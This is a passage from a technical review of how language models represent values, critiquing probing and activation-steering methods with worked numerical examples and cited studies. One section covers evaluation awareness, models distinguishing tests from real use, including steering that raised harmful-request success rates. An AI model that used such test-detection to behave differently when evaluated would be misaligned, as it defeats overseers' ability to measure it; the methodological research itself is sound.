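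*BACH-V* reports no steering control with random directions, which would show how much the answers change when the activations move the same distance in an arbitrary direction. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran such a control in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, a study of whether models can tell tests from real use. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers raised or lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, depending on the sign of the steering vector, and random vectors of the same size did not reproduce the effect.

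The results in *BACH-V* are still some evidence, even without a random-direction control. Random directions should lower the probability of the value's answer about as often as they raise it, so chance is a poor explanation for a rise across many values and models. But that control would not rule out a component that all the probes share, such as one that favours "yes" or "A". Testing for that would require both reversing the answers and steering with mismatched probes. If the probe for rest made models choose the patriotic option as often as the patriotism probe did, the effect would have little to do with patriotism. Zhang and colleagues compared matched and mismatched probes when probing, but they report no such comparison for steering.

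### The missing effect on abstract descriptions

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for why steering left judgments of abstract descriptions unchanged. Abstract values, once encoded, may be "stable representational anchors" that steering can't easily move. Or the descriptions may lie in "safe regions" of activation space, where a shift of this size has no visible effect. They note that the models judged almost every description either clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant.

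This last observation alone may explain the result, without any difference between abstract and concrete values. Suppose steering adds 1 to the log-odds of "yes" for every text. The probability of "yes" then rises from 50% to 73% for a story that starts at 50%, but only from 99.9% to 99.96% or from 0.1% to 0.27% for descriptions that start near the extremes. If half the descriptions start at 99.9% and half at 0.1%, their average rises from 50% to 50.1%, which is too small a change to see on a plot.

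The comparison was also uneven. The researchers kept abstract descriptions on which the models already had a firm answer but removed such stories and scenarios, leaving those that steering could most easily change. Reporting the change in log-odds for every text would show whether steering affects abstract judgments less. Borderline descriptions, such as a paragraph on civic duty that may or may not concern patriotism, would also be a good test.

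The filtering also limits the result for choices to scenarios where the model was fairly undecided beforehand. An intervention that changes those choices may not change firmer ones.

### Why accurate probes can use the wrong feature

Researchers knew well before these studies that a probe can predict a property from something correlated with it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the problem and several attempts to control for it. In one control, Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random label and trained a second probe to predict those labels. If the second probe does nearly as well as the original, the original's accuracy may come from memorising words. In another, Ravichander and colleagues trained the model itself on data where a property was the same in every example and so was useless for the task. Probes could sometimes still predict the property from that model's activations.

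Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use correlated features even when the right feature is sufficient. Their proof is about maximum-margin classifiers, which place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. Logistic regression approaches the same solution when the classes are perfectly separable and training continues long enough.

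A case with four training examples shows how this happens. The first number in each activation depends on the concept and the second on something else:

- with the concept: (1, 1) and (3, −1)
- without the concept: (−1, −1) and (−3, 1)

The sign of the first number gives the right label for all four examples. A probe with weights (1, 0) uses only that number, and its nearest examples are 1 from the boundary. A probe with weights (0.71, 0.71) also classifies all four correctly, but its nearest examples are 1.41 from the boundary. The maximum-margin method therefore chooses the second probe, even though the second number is uncorrelated with the concept across the training set. The second number's sign matches the label only in the two examples that are hardest to classify. A new example at (0.5, −1) has the concept, but the chosen probe gives it a score of −0.35 and so misclassifies it.

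This also affects experiments that remove a concept from a model. Kumar and colleagues built text classifiers that did not use a given concept, then repeatedly trained a probe for the concept and removed the probe's direction from the activations. When the concept correlated with the task, a classifier that detected contradictions between sentences eventually did no better than guessing. The drop would have looked like proof that the classifier had relied on the concept, as it did in the network with two numbers.

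For practical use, they propose testing a classifier on the examples where the usual correlation breaks. Their *spuriousness score* compares its accuracy on those examples with that of a clean classifier, one trained on data where the correlated feature doesn't vary:

ψ = |1 − accuracy / clean accuracy|

A score of 0 means the classifier does as well as the clean one, and a score near 1 means it gets almost all of these examples wrong.

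More recent work on an image model shows that a probe can perform well above chance using only correlated features. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, used ResNet50, a network that classifies photographs. For example, they trained a probe to detect horses and collected photographs without a horse that the probe wrongly classified as containing one. They then trained a second probe with these mistakes as its "horse" examples, so it never learned from a real horse. Across 148 concepts, the second probes correctly classified 74% of test images, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

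The two sets of directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, which Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues take as a sign that ordinary probes depend heavily on such correlations. Some of that similarity arises because the study used the first probe to select the second probe's training images. The 74% accuracy is stronger evidence. Fields and fences may be enough to identify most photographs of horses. Similarly, the word "customer" next to "refund" may be enough to identify most emails in which honesty matters.

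### The same problem in probes for evaluation awareness

The clearest demonstration in a language model that answer layout can skew a probe's results comes from experiments on *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Evaluation awareness isn't a value, so these experiments are only an analogy, and they don't show that layout has skewed the results of any particular value probe.

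Devbunova, whose rewritten prompts misled a probe in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, combined two prompt sources (tests and real users) with two formats (benchmark and casual conversation). Three of the four combinations came from existing datasets: standard test questions, opening lines from a test of dialogue reasoning, and user requests. For the fourth, she had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite user requests as test questions. She matched the lengths of the standard questions and the ordinary requests so the first probe could not simply classify long prompts as tests.

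The table shows how often each probe labelled a prompt as a test. The first probe was trained only on standard test questions and ordinary user requests, as in most earlier work. The second was trained on all four combinations.

| Prompts | Layout | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test questions | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Lines from a dialogue test | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
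| User requests | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten user requests | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe was right 99.4% of the time on the two kinds of prompt it was trained on, but less than 3% of the time on the other two. Tone was not the cause, because user requests in formal academic language but without the benchmark layout still had a rate near zero. Some of the rewritten requests had included an answer by mistake, which hid part of the problem. When Devbunova removed those answers, the false alarm rate rose from 55–70% to about 94%.

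Nayan and colleagues say the second probe recovered a genuine context signal. They may be right, but the probe's test was too easy to show it. The researcher split all the prompts at random into training and test sets, so the probe had already trained on all four kinds of prompt in the test set. If the four kinds form tight clusters whose centres don't all lie in one plane, a linear probe can separate any two of them from the other two. It could therefore learn to tell the datasets apart without detecting anything that tests have in common.

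A simple check is to train a probe on a grouping unrelated to testing, with standard test questions and casual user requests in one group and the other two kinds of prompt in the second. If a probe can learn this grouping just as well, success on the real grouping is weak evidence of a context signal. A stricter check would use new datasets for all four combinations.

Nayan and colleagues also asked the models to classify these prompts as tests or real use. The best model reached an AUROC of only 0.622, and several that had done well on ordinary transcripts did no better than chance. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained probes on one set of questions and tested them on reworded versions of others. The probes' AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, even where the rewording reduced a model's own accuracy from 58% to 34%. The probes were thus robust to rewording, but they could still have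 relied on the questions' subject matter, which the rewording preserved.

Another remedy is to remove the confounding features from the training texts. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) computed the mean difference in activations over 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The resulting direction separated benchmark questions from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each of six models. The direction can't have picked up the benchmark layout from the training pairs, but the benchmark questions and real chats still differed in source as well as purpose.

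The readings barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention being tested. The correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models it was no better than for a random direction. The models rarely mentioned being tested, so there was little to predict. Still, a value probe could fail in the same way, distinguishing two kinds of text without predicting what the model says about its values.

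### A crossed test for value probes

A value probe needs both endorsements and rejections of the value, and neither should go with a particular topic, wording or answer format. Consider a probe that reads a model's activation just before it answers a question about honesty. Suppose the activation has two numbers:

- the first averages +1 when the model endorses honesty and −1 when it rejects it
- the second averages +3 when the model is about to answer "yes" and −3 when it is about to answer "no"

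Both numbers also have independent random noise with a variance of 1. An ordinary questionnaire contains questions such as "Is it important to tell customers the truth?", so "yes" always endorses honesty. The averages are then (1, 3) for endorsement and (−1, −3) for rejection, and the Fisher formula gives probe weights (1, 3). The probe classifies 99.9% of new questions of the same kind correctly.

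When the question is "Is it acceptable to mislead customers?", a model that endorses honesty answers "no", and its average activation is (1, −3). The probe's average score is 1 − 9 = −8, so it almost always classifies the model as rejecting honesty. Only 0.6% of its classifications are right.

If the researcher trains the probe on equal numbers of both kinds of question, the answer no longer helps predict endorsement. The weights become (1, 0), and the results change as follows.

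| Training questions | Accuracy when "yes" endorses honesty | Accuracy when "no" endorses honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Only those where "yes" endorses honesty | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| Equal numbers of both | 84% | 84% |

The better probe has lower accuracy on the ordinary test, so choosing by that accuracy, as researchers often do when selecting a layer, would favour the probe that detects "yes". That probe's spuriousness score on the reversed questions is 1 − 0.006/0.84, or about 0.99.

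The next step is to test the probe on combinations that were not in its training data. Leaving out just one of the four combinations of endorsement and answer doesn't work well, because the remaining three are unbalanced. Without rejections with the answer "yes", every rejection in the training data comes with "no". In the example, a probe trained on the other three combinations, with equal numbers of rejections and endorsements, classifies only 41% of the missing combination correctly, even though the activation contains a usable signal for endorsement.

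Adding topic and wording makes a fairer test possible. Let each question concern either a shop or a family, and either use the word "honest" or avoid it. With endorsement or rejection and "yes" or "no", this makes sixteen combinations. Give each combination one point for each of these features:

- the model rejects honesty
- the setting is a family
- the question avoids the word "honest"
- the answer is "no"

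Researchers can train the probe on the eight combinations with an even number of points and test it on the eight with an odd number. For example, an endorsement about a shop that uses the word "honest" and has the answer "yes" has no points, so it belongs in the training set. The same case with the answer "no" has one point, so it belongs in the test set.

In the training half, endorsement is equally common for both settings, both wordings and both answers, and for every pairing of these, so a probe can't predict endorsement from any one or two of them. It could only use the combination of all three, and because that combination predicts the opposite label in the test half, such a probe would score below chance there. Researchers should report accuracy for each combination, since an average can hide a complete failure in some of them. Devbunova's first probe averaged 51% accuracy over all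 four kinds of prompt, about the same as guessing, even though its predictions matched the layout almost perfectly.

Filling all sixteen combinations may be difficult. A researcher can choose the setting and the wording but not whether the model endorses honesty, and models trained to be honest will seldom reject it outright. Close dilemmas, in which honesty competes with kindness or loyalty, should produce more variation. Written passages for and against honesty would be easier to use, but a probe trained on them might detect only the author's attitude, because a model can read an argument for lying without becoming more inclined to lie.

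## Steering studies: when a push changes judgments and choices

A successful steering experiment shows that a vector is sufficient to change a model's behaviour, but only at the layer and strength tested and on the prompts used. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) calls such a vector a control handle.

Researchers can easily go from showing that steering changes a model's outputs to claiming that the model ordinarily uses the vector's direction. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could take about half to mean more than the evidence supported. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process images as well as text, uses steering on the grounds that a direction must affect a model's outputs before anyone can conclude that the model uses it. Such an effect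 is necessary for that conclusion but not sufficient.

Steering along a direction can change a model's choices even if the model doesn't use that direction on ordinary prompts. Suppose the log-odds of the honest email are 2h + 3u, where h and u are the model's activations along two directions. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of one option's probability to the other's, so 0 means 50%.) Earlier layers set h but leave u at zero on every ordinary prompt. Adding one unit along u raises the log-odds by 3, compared with 2 for one unit along h. But removing u from ordinary runs changes nothing, because u is already zero.

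Removal can also exaggerate a direction's importance, because it can push the component along that direction far from any value the model normally produces. Suppose the component lies between 9 and 11 on every ordinary prompt, and each unit adds 0.5 to the log-odds. Differences between these prompts therefore change the log-odds by at most 1 through this component, but removing it sets it to zero and lowers the log-odds by about 5.

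Resampling avoids this problem. The researcher replaces only the component along the direction with its value from another run. For example, a value of 11 from an email that admitted the mistake might replace a value of 9 from one that blamed the courier. If the choice moves towards the one made in the other run, then ordinary variation along the direction affects the choice. For patching, Joshi and colleagues recommend testing both whether a state can produce a behaviour and whether replacing it stops the behaviour. The same advice applies to directions.

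A vector can control a behaviour without matching any stable concept. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) describes a vector that affects whether a model calls a tool, although activations at tool-using steps don't consistently align with it. In a 70-billion-parameter model, a linear probe separated "Code" headings from "Reasoning" headings almost perfectly, but another direction was more effective for steering. The paper's hypothesis is that the heading format concentrates the decision in a single token, where steering works even if the concept has no consistent direction.

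### One axis for values, sentiment and facts

Lu and colleagues offer the most ambitious steering evidence for a shared representation. They argue that models judge what is good and what is true along one dimension, which they call the valence-assent axis.

The axis comes from value statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option". Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct answered A for support or B for opposition, and in a second version it gave a rating from 0 to 9. The researchers extracted the axis by running principal component analysis on the activations at the last token of each prompt. They used 134 of the 175 statements, chosen so that the model supported about half of them.

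At layer 28 of 48, the direction accounted for 26.3% of the variance, and readings along it correlated at 0.892 with the model's decisions. The researchers chose this layer because the directions from the two answer formats correlated most strongly there, at 0.761.

They built a valence axis in the same way, from judgments of whether single words were positive or negative. The words' readings on this axis correlated at 0.964 with their readings on the original axis, close to the 0.995 for the alphabet task. However, the vectors were much less alike. The original axis had a similarity of 0.556 to the valence axis and 0.640 to the alphabet axis. Across all eight models, these similarities ranged from 0.327 to 0.684 for valence and from 0.382 to 0.804 for the alphabet task.

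Readings along two different axes can correlate strongly because the items fall into two groups. Suppose activations average (5, 5) when the model is about to answer "right" and (−5, −5) when it is about to answer "wrong", with independent noise of variance 1 in each number. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but the readings along them correlate at 0.96, so a correlation near 1 may show only that both axes separate the two answers.

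The steering results are better evidence. Lu and colleagues added multiples of the axis, using a range of strengths over which the model's average support for the value statements rose steadily. This choice guaranteed an effect on those statements, but not on other tasks. Steering towards support also made the model rate news headlines as more positive, whether it answered with letters (coefficient 0.734) or numbers (0.839). All eight models showed this effect. The coefficients are probably standardised, since no outcome between 0 and 1 could have a slope above 0.68 over the strengths tested. If so, they show how consistent the effect was rather than how large.

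Steering also changed the models' arguments. In one task, a model had to reason about whether "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet and then answer "right" or "wrong". Steering against the correct answer made the models less accurate and produced more false arguments that were consistent with their answers. Each unit of steering towards the correct answer cut the odds of such an argument, relative to a sound one, by a factor of about 11. On 30 factual questions, the factor was about 19. On whether toads are frogs, steering towards "no" produced an argument about their differences, and steering towards "yes" produced one about taxonomy.

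Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis sets a judgment and the model then reasons to support it. Some of their printed examples don't fit this account. Under a strong push towards "right", Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct reasoned correctly that "house" comes before "ice", but then answered that the opposite claim was right. On 30 debatable statements, steering also affected the stance of the conclusion more consistently than the stance of the reasoning (0.785 versus 0.467). The alphabetical-order result covers only Qwen models, because the other model families were too inaccurate on the task even without steering.

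### Approval, agreement or a favoured answer

A general tendency to assent would explain many of these effects. Lu and colleagues partly accept this, which is why the axis has "assent" in its name, but they hold that it also carries valence, or how good something is.

The alphabet task results suggest that the readings track whether the model is about to agree with a claim more than whether the claim is true. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct judged only 51% of the claims correctly. The readings predicted the model's answers perfectly (AUROC 1.000) but were much worse at predicting the correct answers (AUROC 0.706).

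The best evidence for valence comes from a task with no claim to agree with, in which the model chose between two words in a neutral context, such as "honest" and "deceptive". Steering moved its choices towards the positive word over 80 such pairs (coefficient 0.795). It had no average effect on 20 neutral pairs, such as "banana" and "apple" (0.03), but this doesn't rule out effects on individual pairs. Neither word in a neutral pair is the positive one, so if steering favoured the first word in some pairs and the second in others, the effects could cancel out.

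To separate valence from agreement, researchers need questions on which the two favour different answers. For example, if a model is asked whether it is right to call a headline about an earthquake negative, a push towards agreement favours "right", while a push towards positivity favours "wrong". Some of Lu and colleagues' factual questions come close to this, because "yes" is the unwelcome answer to "Can Apple computers get viruses?" and "Can sharks get cancer?". Separate results for such questions would help show whether steering shifts valence or agreement.

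Answer tokens could also explain the result, because A always meant support in the task that produced the axis. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that vectors often work better when the desired answer is one particular letter or word. The favoured letter was A for some datasets and B for others.

Lu and colleagues ran several controls that together make a preference for one letter or position an unlikely explanation for their results. They used the letters M and N for the headlines, and tested number ratings, whole words and written arguments. In the word-choice task they varied the order of the options, so a push towards the first option can't explain the result. The controls don't rule out a general push towards affirmative answers, such as "yes", "right" and high ratings, but that is hard to distinguish from agreement.

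As Lu and colleagues interpret it, the axis doesn't represent honesty in particular. The word-choice result pools "honest" and "deceptive" with pairs such as "profitable" and "unprofitable" or "happy" and "sad". The model also only makes judgments in these tasks and never has to act, so the results don't connect the values it states with the values it acts on. And since every intervention adds a multiple of the axis, the study shows only that the axis is sufficient to change decisions. Its close correlation with unsteered decisions makes it plausible that the model ordinarily uses the axis, but the correlation would be just as close if the axis merely recorded a decision made elsewhere in the network.

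Another useful control is a vector with a known effect on something else. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), a study of valence steering and models' choices between zones, includes vectors for indoor or outdoor, large or small, and fast or slow. The researchers first checked that these vectors worked by asking the model to describe its surroundings with one of the two words. In most cases, steering moved the answer towards the intended word. A random vector might leave a choice unchanged because it has no effect on anything, but this check rules out that explanation for the vectors that pass it.

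### Averages hide effects in the wrong direction

An average steering effect can hide many failures. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined this in Llama 2-7B-Chat with 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour. The dataset on impatience asks, for example, whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. For each behaviour, Braun computed the mean difference in layer 13 activations over 250 pairs of answers and used it to steer the model on 500 new questions. Braun measured the effect as the change in the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour, minus the change in the logit of the other answer.

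Steering had the intended effect on average, but it moved about a third of all answers the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. A vector that makes a model more impatient on average may therefore make it more patient on a large minority of questions.

Steering was more reliable when the differences within individual pairs of training activations pointed in nearly the same direction as their average, and when the two sets of activations overlapped less along that direction. Braun infers that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

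Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found similar predictors in six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, using 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (total variance with the property + total variance without it)

Here μ is the difference between the two groups' means. If the means are 5 apart and the variances over all dimensions add up to 50 in each group, the ratio is 5²/(50 + 50), or 0.25. Across the models, the ratio correlated at 0.76 with steerability, the amount by which the logit difference rises per unit of steering strength. The correlation was still 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer.

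To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations in which they knew the true direction. The higher the ratio, the closer the mean difference tended to be to that direction (rank correlation 0.91). They stress that these results are correlational and that a third factor could drive both the ratio and steerability. Still, noisy estimation is a plausible reason for weak steering. A vector derived from decisions may steer worse than one derived from questionnaires simply because the decision data are noisier.

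Braun compared seven ways to write the prompts used to train steering vectors. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, depending on which prompts produced them, but they tended to succeed on the same datasets, often with correlations above 0.8. On individual questions, the correlations were much more mixed, and some were negative. Because two vectors can have similar average effects while changing the answers to different questions, researchers looking for a common mechanism should compare effects question by question.

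### Where the push works

The effect of steering also depends on the layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which word that layer would predict. It measured how often this word was correct for 24 concepts, such as which continent a country is in. In five models, a concept's best score at any layer correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect. Some of this correlation comes from concepts that the logit lens never detects and steering never changes. Without them, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three.

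In Gemma-2-2B, steering with a vector for Paris had no effect at the middle layer, where steering is often applied. At layer 22 of 26, it made the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". A trained probe detected a concept with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, including those where steering did nothing. A failure to steer at one layer is therefore weak evidence against a mechanism, and the best layer for steering questionnaire answers may differ from the best layer for steering decisions.

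Billa's explanation is that steering works when the model's output step turns the vector into the target word. Successful steering near the output therefore doesn't by itself show that the model's underlying representations changed. A push there can make "Paris" more likely without changing where the model represents Big Ben as being. Similarly, it can make "yes" more likely without changing a value.

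### Moving a vector to another task

A vector for a shared variable should work outside the task that produced it. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested this for 36 writing preferences, such as sarcasm, formal tone and rhetorical questions. They built each vector from answers to general questions, such as ones about public speaking, written with and without the style. They then used the vectors to steer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 emails and 125 summaries.

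Many vectors worked less well on the new tasks, especially on summaries. In both models, second-person narration and structure with headers transferred poorly, while tweet style became much stronger. Part of this change may come from the scoring, because GPT-4.1-mini rated the original answers from 0 to 100 and GPT-4o rated the emails and summaries from −2 to 2.

A second experiment avoids that problem by keeping the original questions and judge. When Subbiah and colleagues applied two vectors at once, the average score for the two styles was 16 to 40 points lower than when they applied each vector alone, depending on the model and how they combined the vectors.

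The same question arises for values as for style when a steering vector derived from questionnaires fails to change a model's decisions. The two tasks may use separate mechanisms. Or they may share one, but the decision task favours a different answer too strongly for the vector to overcome.

### The same push on close and firm choices

This is saturation, which may also have hidden the effect of steering on *BACH-V*'s abstract descriptions. Two theoretical accounts predict saturation. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models steering as adding a constant to the log-odds of a concept, so the concept's probability follows an S-shaped curve as steering strength increases. The paper also finds this pattern in experiments. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a similar rule for a simplified language model, where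 steering multiplies the odds between any two tokens by a factor that grows exponentially with strength.

Suppose the shop's model must choose between an honest email admitting the mistake and one blaming the courier. In one case, the parcel was cheap and the choice is close. In the other, the employer has forbidden any admission of fault. The probability of the honest email is 1/(1 + e^−x), where x is its log-odds.

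| Case | Log-odds before | Push | Log-odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close choice | −1 | 2 | 1 | 27% | 73% |
| Firm choice | −6 | 2 | −4 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Firm choice, stronger push | −6 | 5.86 | −0.14 | 0.2% | 46% |

The push of 2 acts on the same variable in the first two cases, but it flips the close choice and barely changes the firm one. A researcher who looked only at the emails might wrongly conclude that the model uses honesty in one case but not in the other. The stronger push raises the probability in the firm case by 46 percentage points, as much as the push of 2 does in the close case, so equal changes in probability can come from very unequal changes inside the model.

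Saturation may not explain every weak effect. Billa uses it to explain why steering raised the probability of "she" by only about 0.01, from about 0.4. But a single choice at 40% is not saturated, since adding 1 to its log-odds would raise it to 64%. The explanation works only if 0.4 is an average over prompts on which the model was nearly certain one way or the other.

Steering at many strengths helps reveal saturation, provided the outputs stay coherent. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) compared steering in chat with steering in agent tasks. In one case with OLMo-2-7B, the agent's response rose to 0.995 at strength 30, then fell to −0.005 at strength 43 as its outputs broke down. A curve fitted to all the strengths put the agent's midpoint 20.4 units above the one for chat, which suggests that the agent is harder to steer, but the agent's measured response had crossed one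 half at a strength 3.6 units lower than in chat, which suggests the opposite.

Comparing log-odds removes the distortion from saturation, but it doesn't show whether statements and decisions share a mechanism. Suppose both depend on one variable z, and adding one unit to z raises the log-odds by 4 for the statement but only 1 for the decision. The shifts differ even though the variable is the same. In the network with separate numbers s and d, adding the vector (2, 2) raises both log-odds by 2. If both start at −1, both probabilities rise from 27% to 73% without any shared variable.

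A more informative experiment would compare two vectors, one built from statements and one from decisions. If both tasks depend on z and the vectors change nothing else that matters, the ratio of the two effects will be 4 to 1 for both vectors. In the network with separate numbers, the mean difference from statements was (4, 2), and the one from decisions would be (2, 4). The first vector changes the statement twice as much as the decision, and the second does the reverse. A constant ratio would be better evidence of sharing than equal effects, but not proof, because two sets of similar prompts could give vectors with the same mixture of s and d.

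## Measurements of what else steering changes

Two vectors that shift a model's statements and decisions in the same ratio may both be changing a shared value, or they may both be making the model wordier. In *The Value Axis* (2026), steering along one direction changed a model's stated confidence, how often it backtracked in maths problems and how verbose its code was. The paper interprets this direction as the model's sense of whether it is on the right track. So steering that changes both a model's questionnaire answers and an email it writes does not necessarily act on a moral value.

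Suppose a researcher steers the shop's model along an honesty vector, and both its stated honesty and the rated honesty of its emails go up. Several off-target effects could produce this result:

- **Longer answers.** A longer self-description has more room to mention honesty, and a longer email has more room for details about the lost parcel. A judge may score both as more honest.
- **More agreement.** The model assents more readily, both to the questionnaire's portraits and to the honest email.
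- **Less coherence.** Suppose the model rated honesty at 2 out of 6 and chose the honest one of two emails 20% of the time. If steering makes it answer at random, the average rating rises to 3.5 and the share of honest emails to 50%.

### How often behaviours change together

Steering one behaviour often changes others too. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) listed 67 behaviours of AI assistants, such as showing empathy, refusing borderline requests and volunteering suggestions. They built mean-difference vectors for these behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and kept the 47 to 52 vectors per model that reliably changed the intended behaviour. They steered each model at five strengths on 96 prompts. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

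Steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33% of the pairs tested in Gemma-3-4B, and in about half of those in the other two models. The median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths, but some were much larger. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards clearer explanations of its policies raised its initiative score by 1.09 points. Pairs of behaviours that can hardly occur together, such as answering only what was asked and volunteering suggestions, don't explain the result, because they were no more common among the side effects than among all pairs.

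A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in these effects. It ranged from taking more initiative, giving more examples and explaining more background to giving short, punchy answers. In unsteered answers, the largest pattern accounted for no more than 10% of the variance in scores, so the way the judge scores answers doesn't fully explain the pattern under steering. An honesty vector that also makes answers more elaborate could raise the scores of both self-descriptions and emails.

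Many side effects remained after Ong and colleagues removed this axis. In 43–50% of the significant side effects, most of the effect lay outside the axis, and 80–85% kept their sign. But the median remaining effect was only 0.08 to 0.14 points, close to the smallest the experiment could reliably detect, so some of what remained may be noise.

The side effects weren't always mutual either. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18–26% had opposite signs. A single shared variable can't produce that pattern on its own, because steering through it would give both effects the same sign. Researchers could use this to test whether two behaviours share a value representation. If a vector from questionnaires makes decisions more honest, but a vector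 from decisions makes the model describe itself as less honest, at least one of the vectors is changing something other than a shared representation of honesty.

Some behaviours also respond to almost any steering vector. The behaviour being measured explained 34–49% of the variation in the size of side effects, while the behaviour being steered explained only 5–15%. If rated honesty is one of these sensitive behaviours, we can infer little about a vector from a large shift in honesty.

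### Side effects of steering and prompting

Most of the behaviours in that study concern style and helpfulness. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents SteerScope, a set of 15 measures that also covers damage to a model's abilities and safety. One scores how clearly an answer expresses the intended concept. Eleven cover side effects on fluency, relevance, knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, social bias, truthfulness, refusals and resistance to jailbreaks. The other three concern transfer to other languages and dependence on training data.

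Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using up to 500 concepts. Their main prompting method had another language model write a short instruction to include the concept, then placed it before the user's request. No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than this prompting method without causing larger side effects. A-PSR, which learns how strongly to steer at each token, raised concept expression in the larger model by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, while the eleven side-effect measures worsened by an average of 12% of their ranges.

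The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B on English prompts, with all three measures on the scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Steering with the mean difference, a common choice in research on values, reduced fluency almost as much as it increased expression of the concept. Relevance may have fallen more than it would for a value, because the training examples put concepts into answers even where they didn't fit the question, whereas an email, for example, can become more honest without going off topic.

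The comparison with prompting doesn't depend much on how the side effects are weighted. Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights for each model. In over 99.8% of them, no other method had both stronger expression and smaller side effects than prompting. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, this held for 89% of the sets for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one.

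A low total doesn't rule out changes that matter for a test of shared values. The total counts improvements as negative damage, so gains on one measure can cancel losses on another. Weak steering sometimes raised scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the gains disappeared or became losses when Yang and colleagues reversed the vector. A vector that made the model agree more readily without reducing its fluency or knowledge might also score close to zero.

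The side effects of steering also depend on the prompts. With prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, 11 of 13 methods reduced the answers' relevance more than they did with English prompts, though with most methods the answers expressed the concept about as strongly. So a researcher who checks coherence only on questionnaires can't assume that the model's decisions are equally coherent.

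Prompting has smaller side effects than steering, but it isn't a better test of whether statements and decisions share a mechanism. A model told to value honesty can follow that instruction through different mechanisms when it answers the questionnaire and when it writes the email.

### When changing one value should change others

Some side effects of steering are what a real value system would produce. Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. In *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009) led people to give some values more importance. Compatible values also became more important to them, opposed values became less important, and values at right angles on the circle did not change. In another experiment, reminding people of achievement helped them complete puzzles but made them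 less helpful to the experimenter. Several well-known results from reminders of this kind later failed to replicate, so the experiment on changing values is safer to rely on.

Schwartz's scheme classes honesty as a benevolence value. A vector that gave benevolence more weight should therefore also favour loyalty and equality, work against wealth and ambition, and have little effect on creativity. A vector that made the model agree more in general would instead raise all of these values. Measuring the other values can help to distinguish these two effects. A vector that changes only honesty isn't necessarily a better representation of it.

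Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested language models against a version of the circle with 20 values. They built vectors from about 200 questions per value, each with one answer that reflected the value and one neutral answer. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, before instruction tuning, similarities between the mean difference vectors correlated at 0.46 with closeness on the circle. The best method, which used a sparse autoencoder, reached 0.51. For vectors trained directly to produce the right answers, the correlation was only 0.03 to 0.12, although they steered the intended value almost as well. In the instruction-tuned version, the correlation was 0.24 for the mean difference and 0.33 for the best method.

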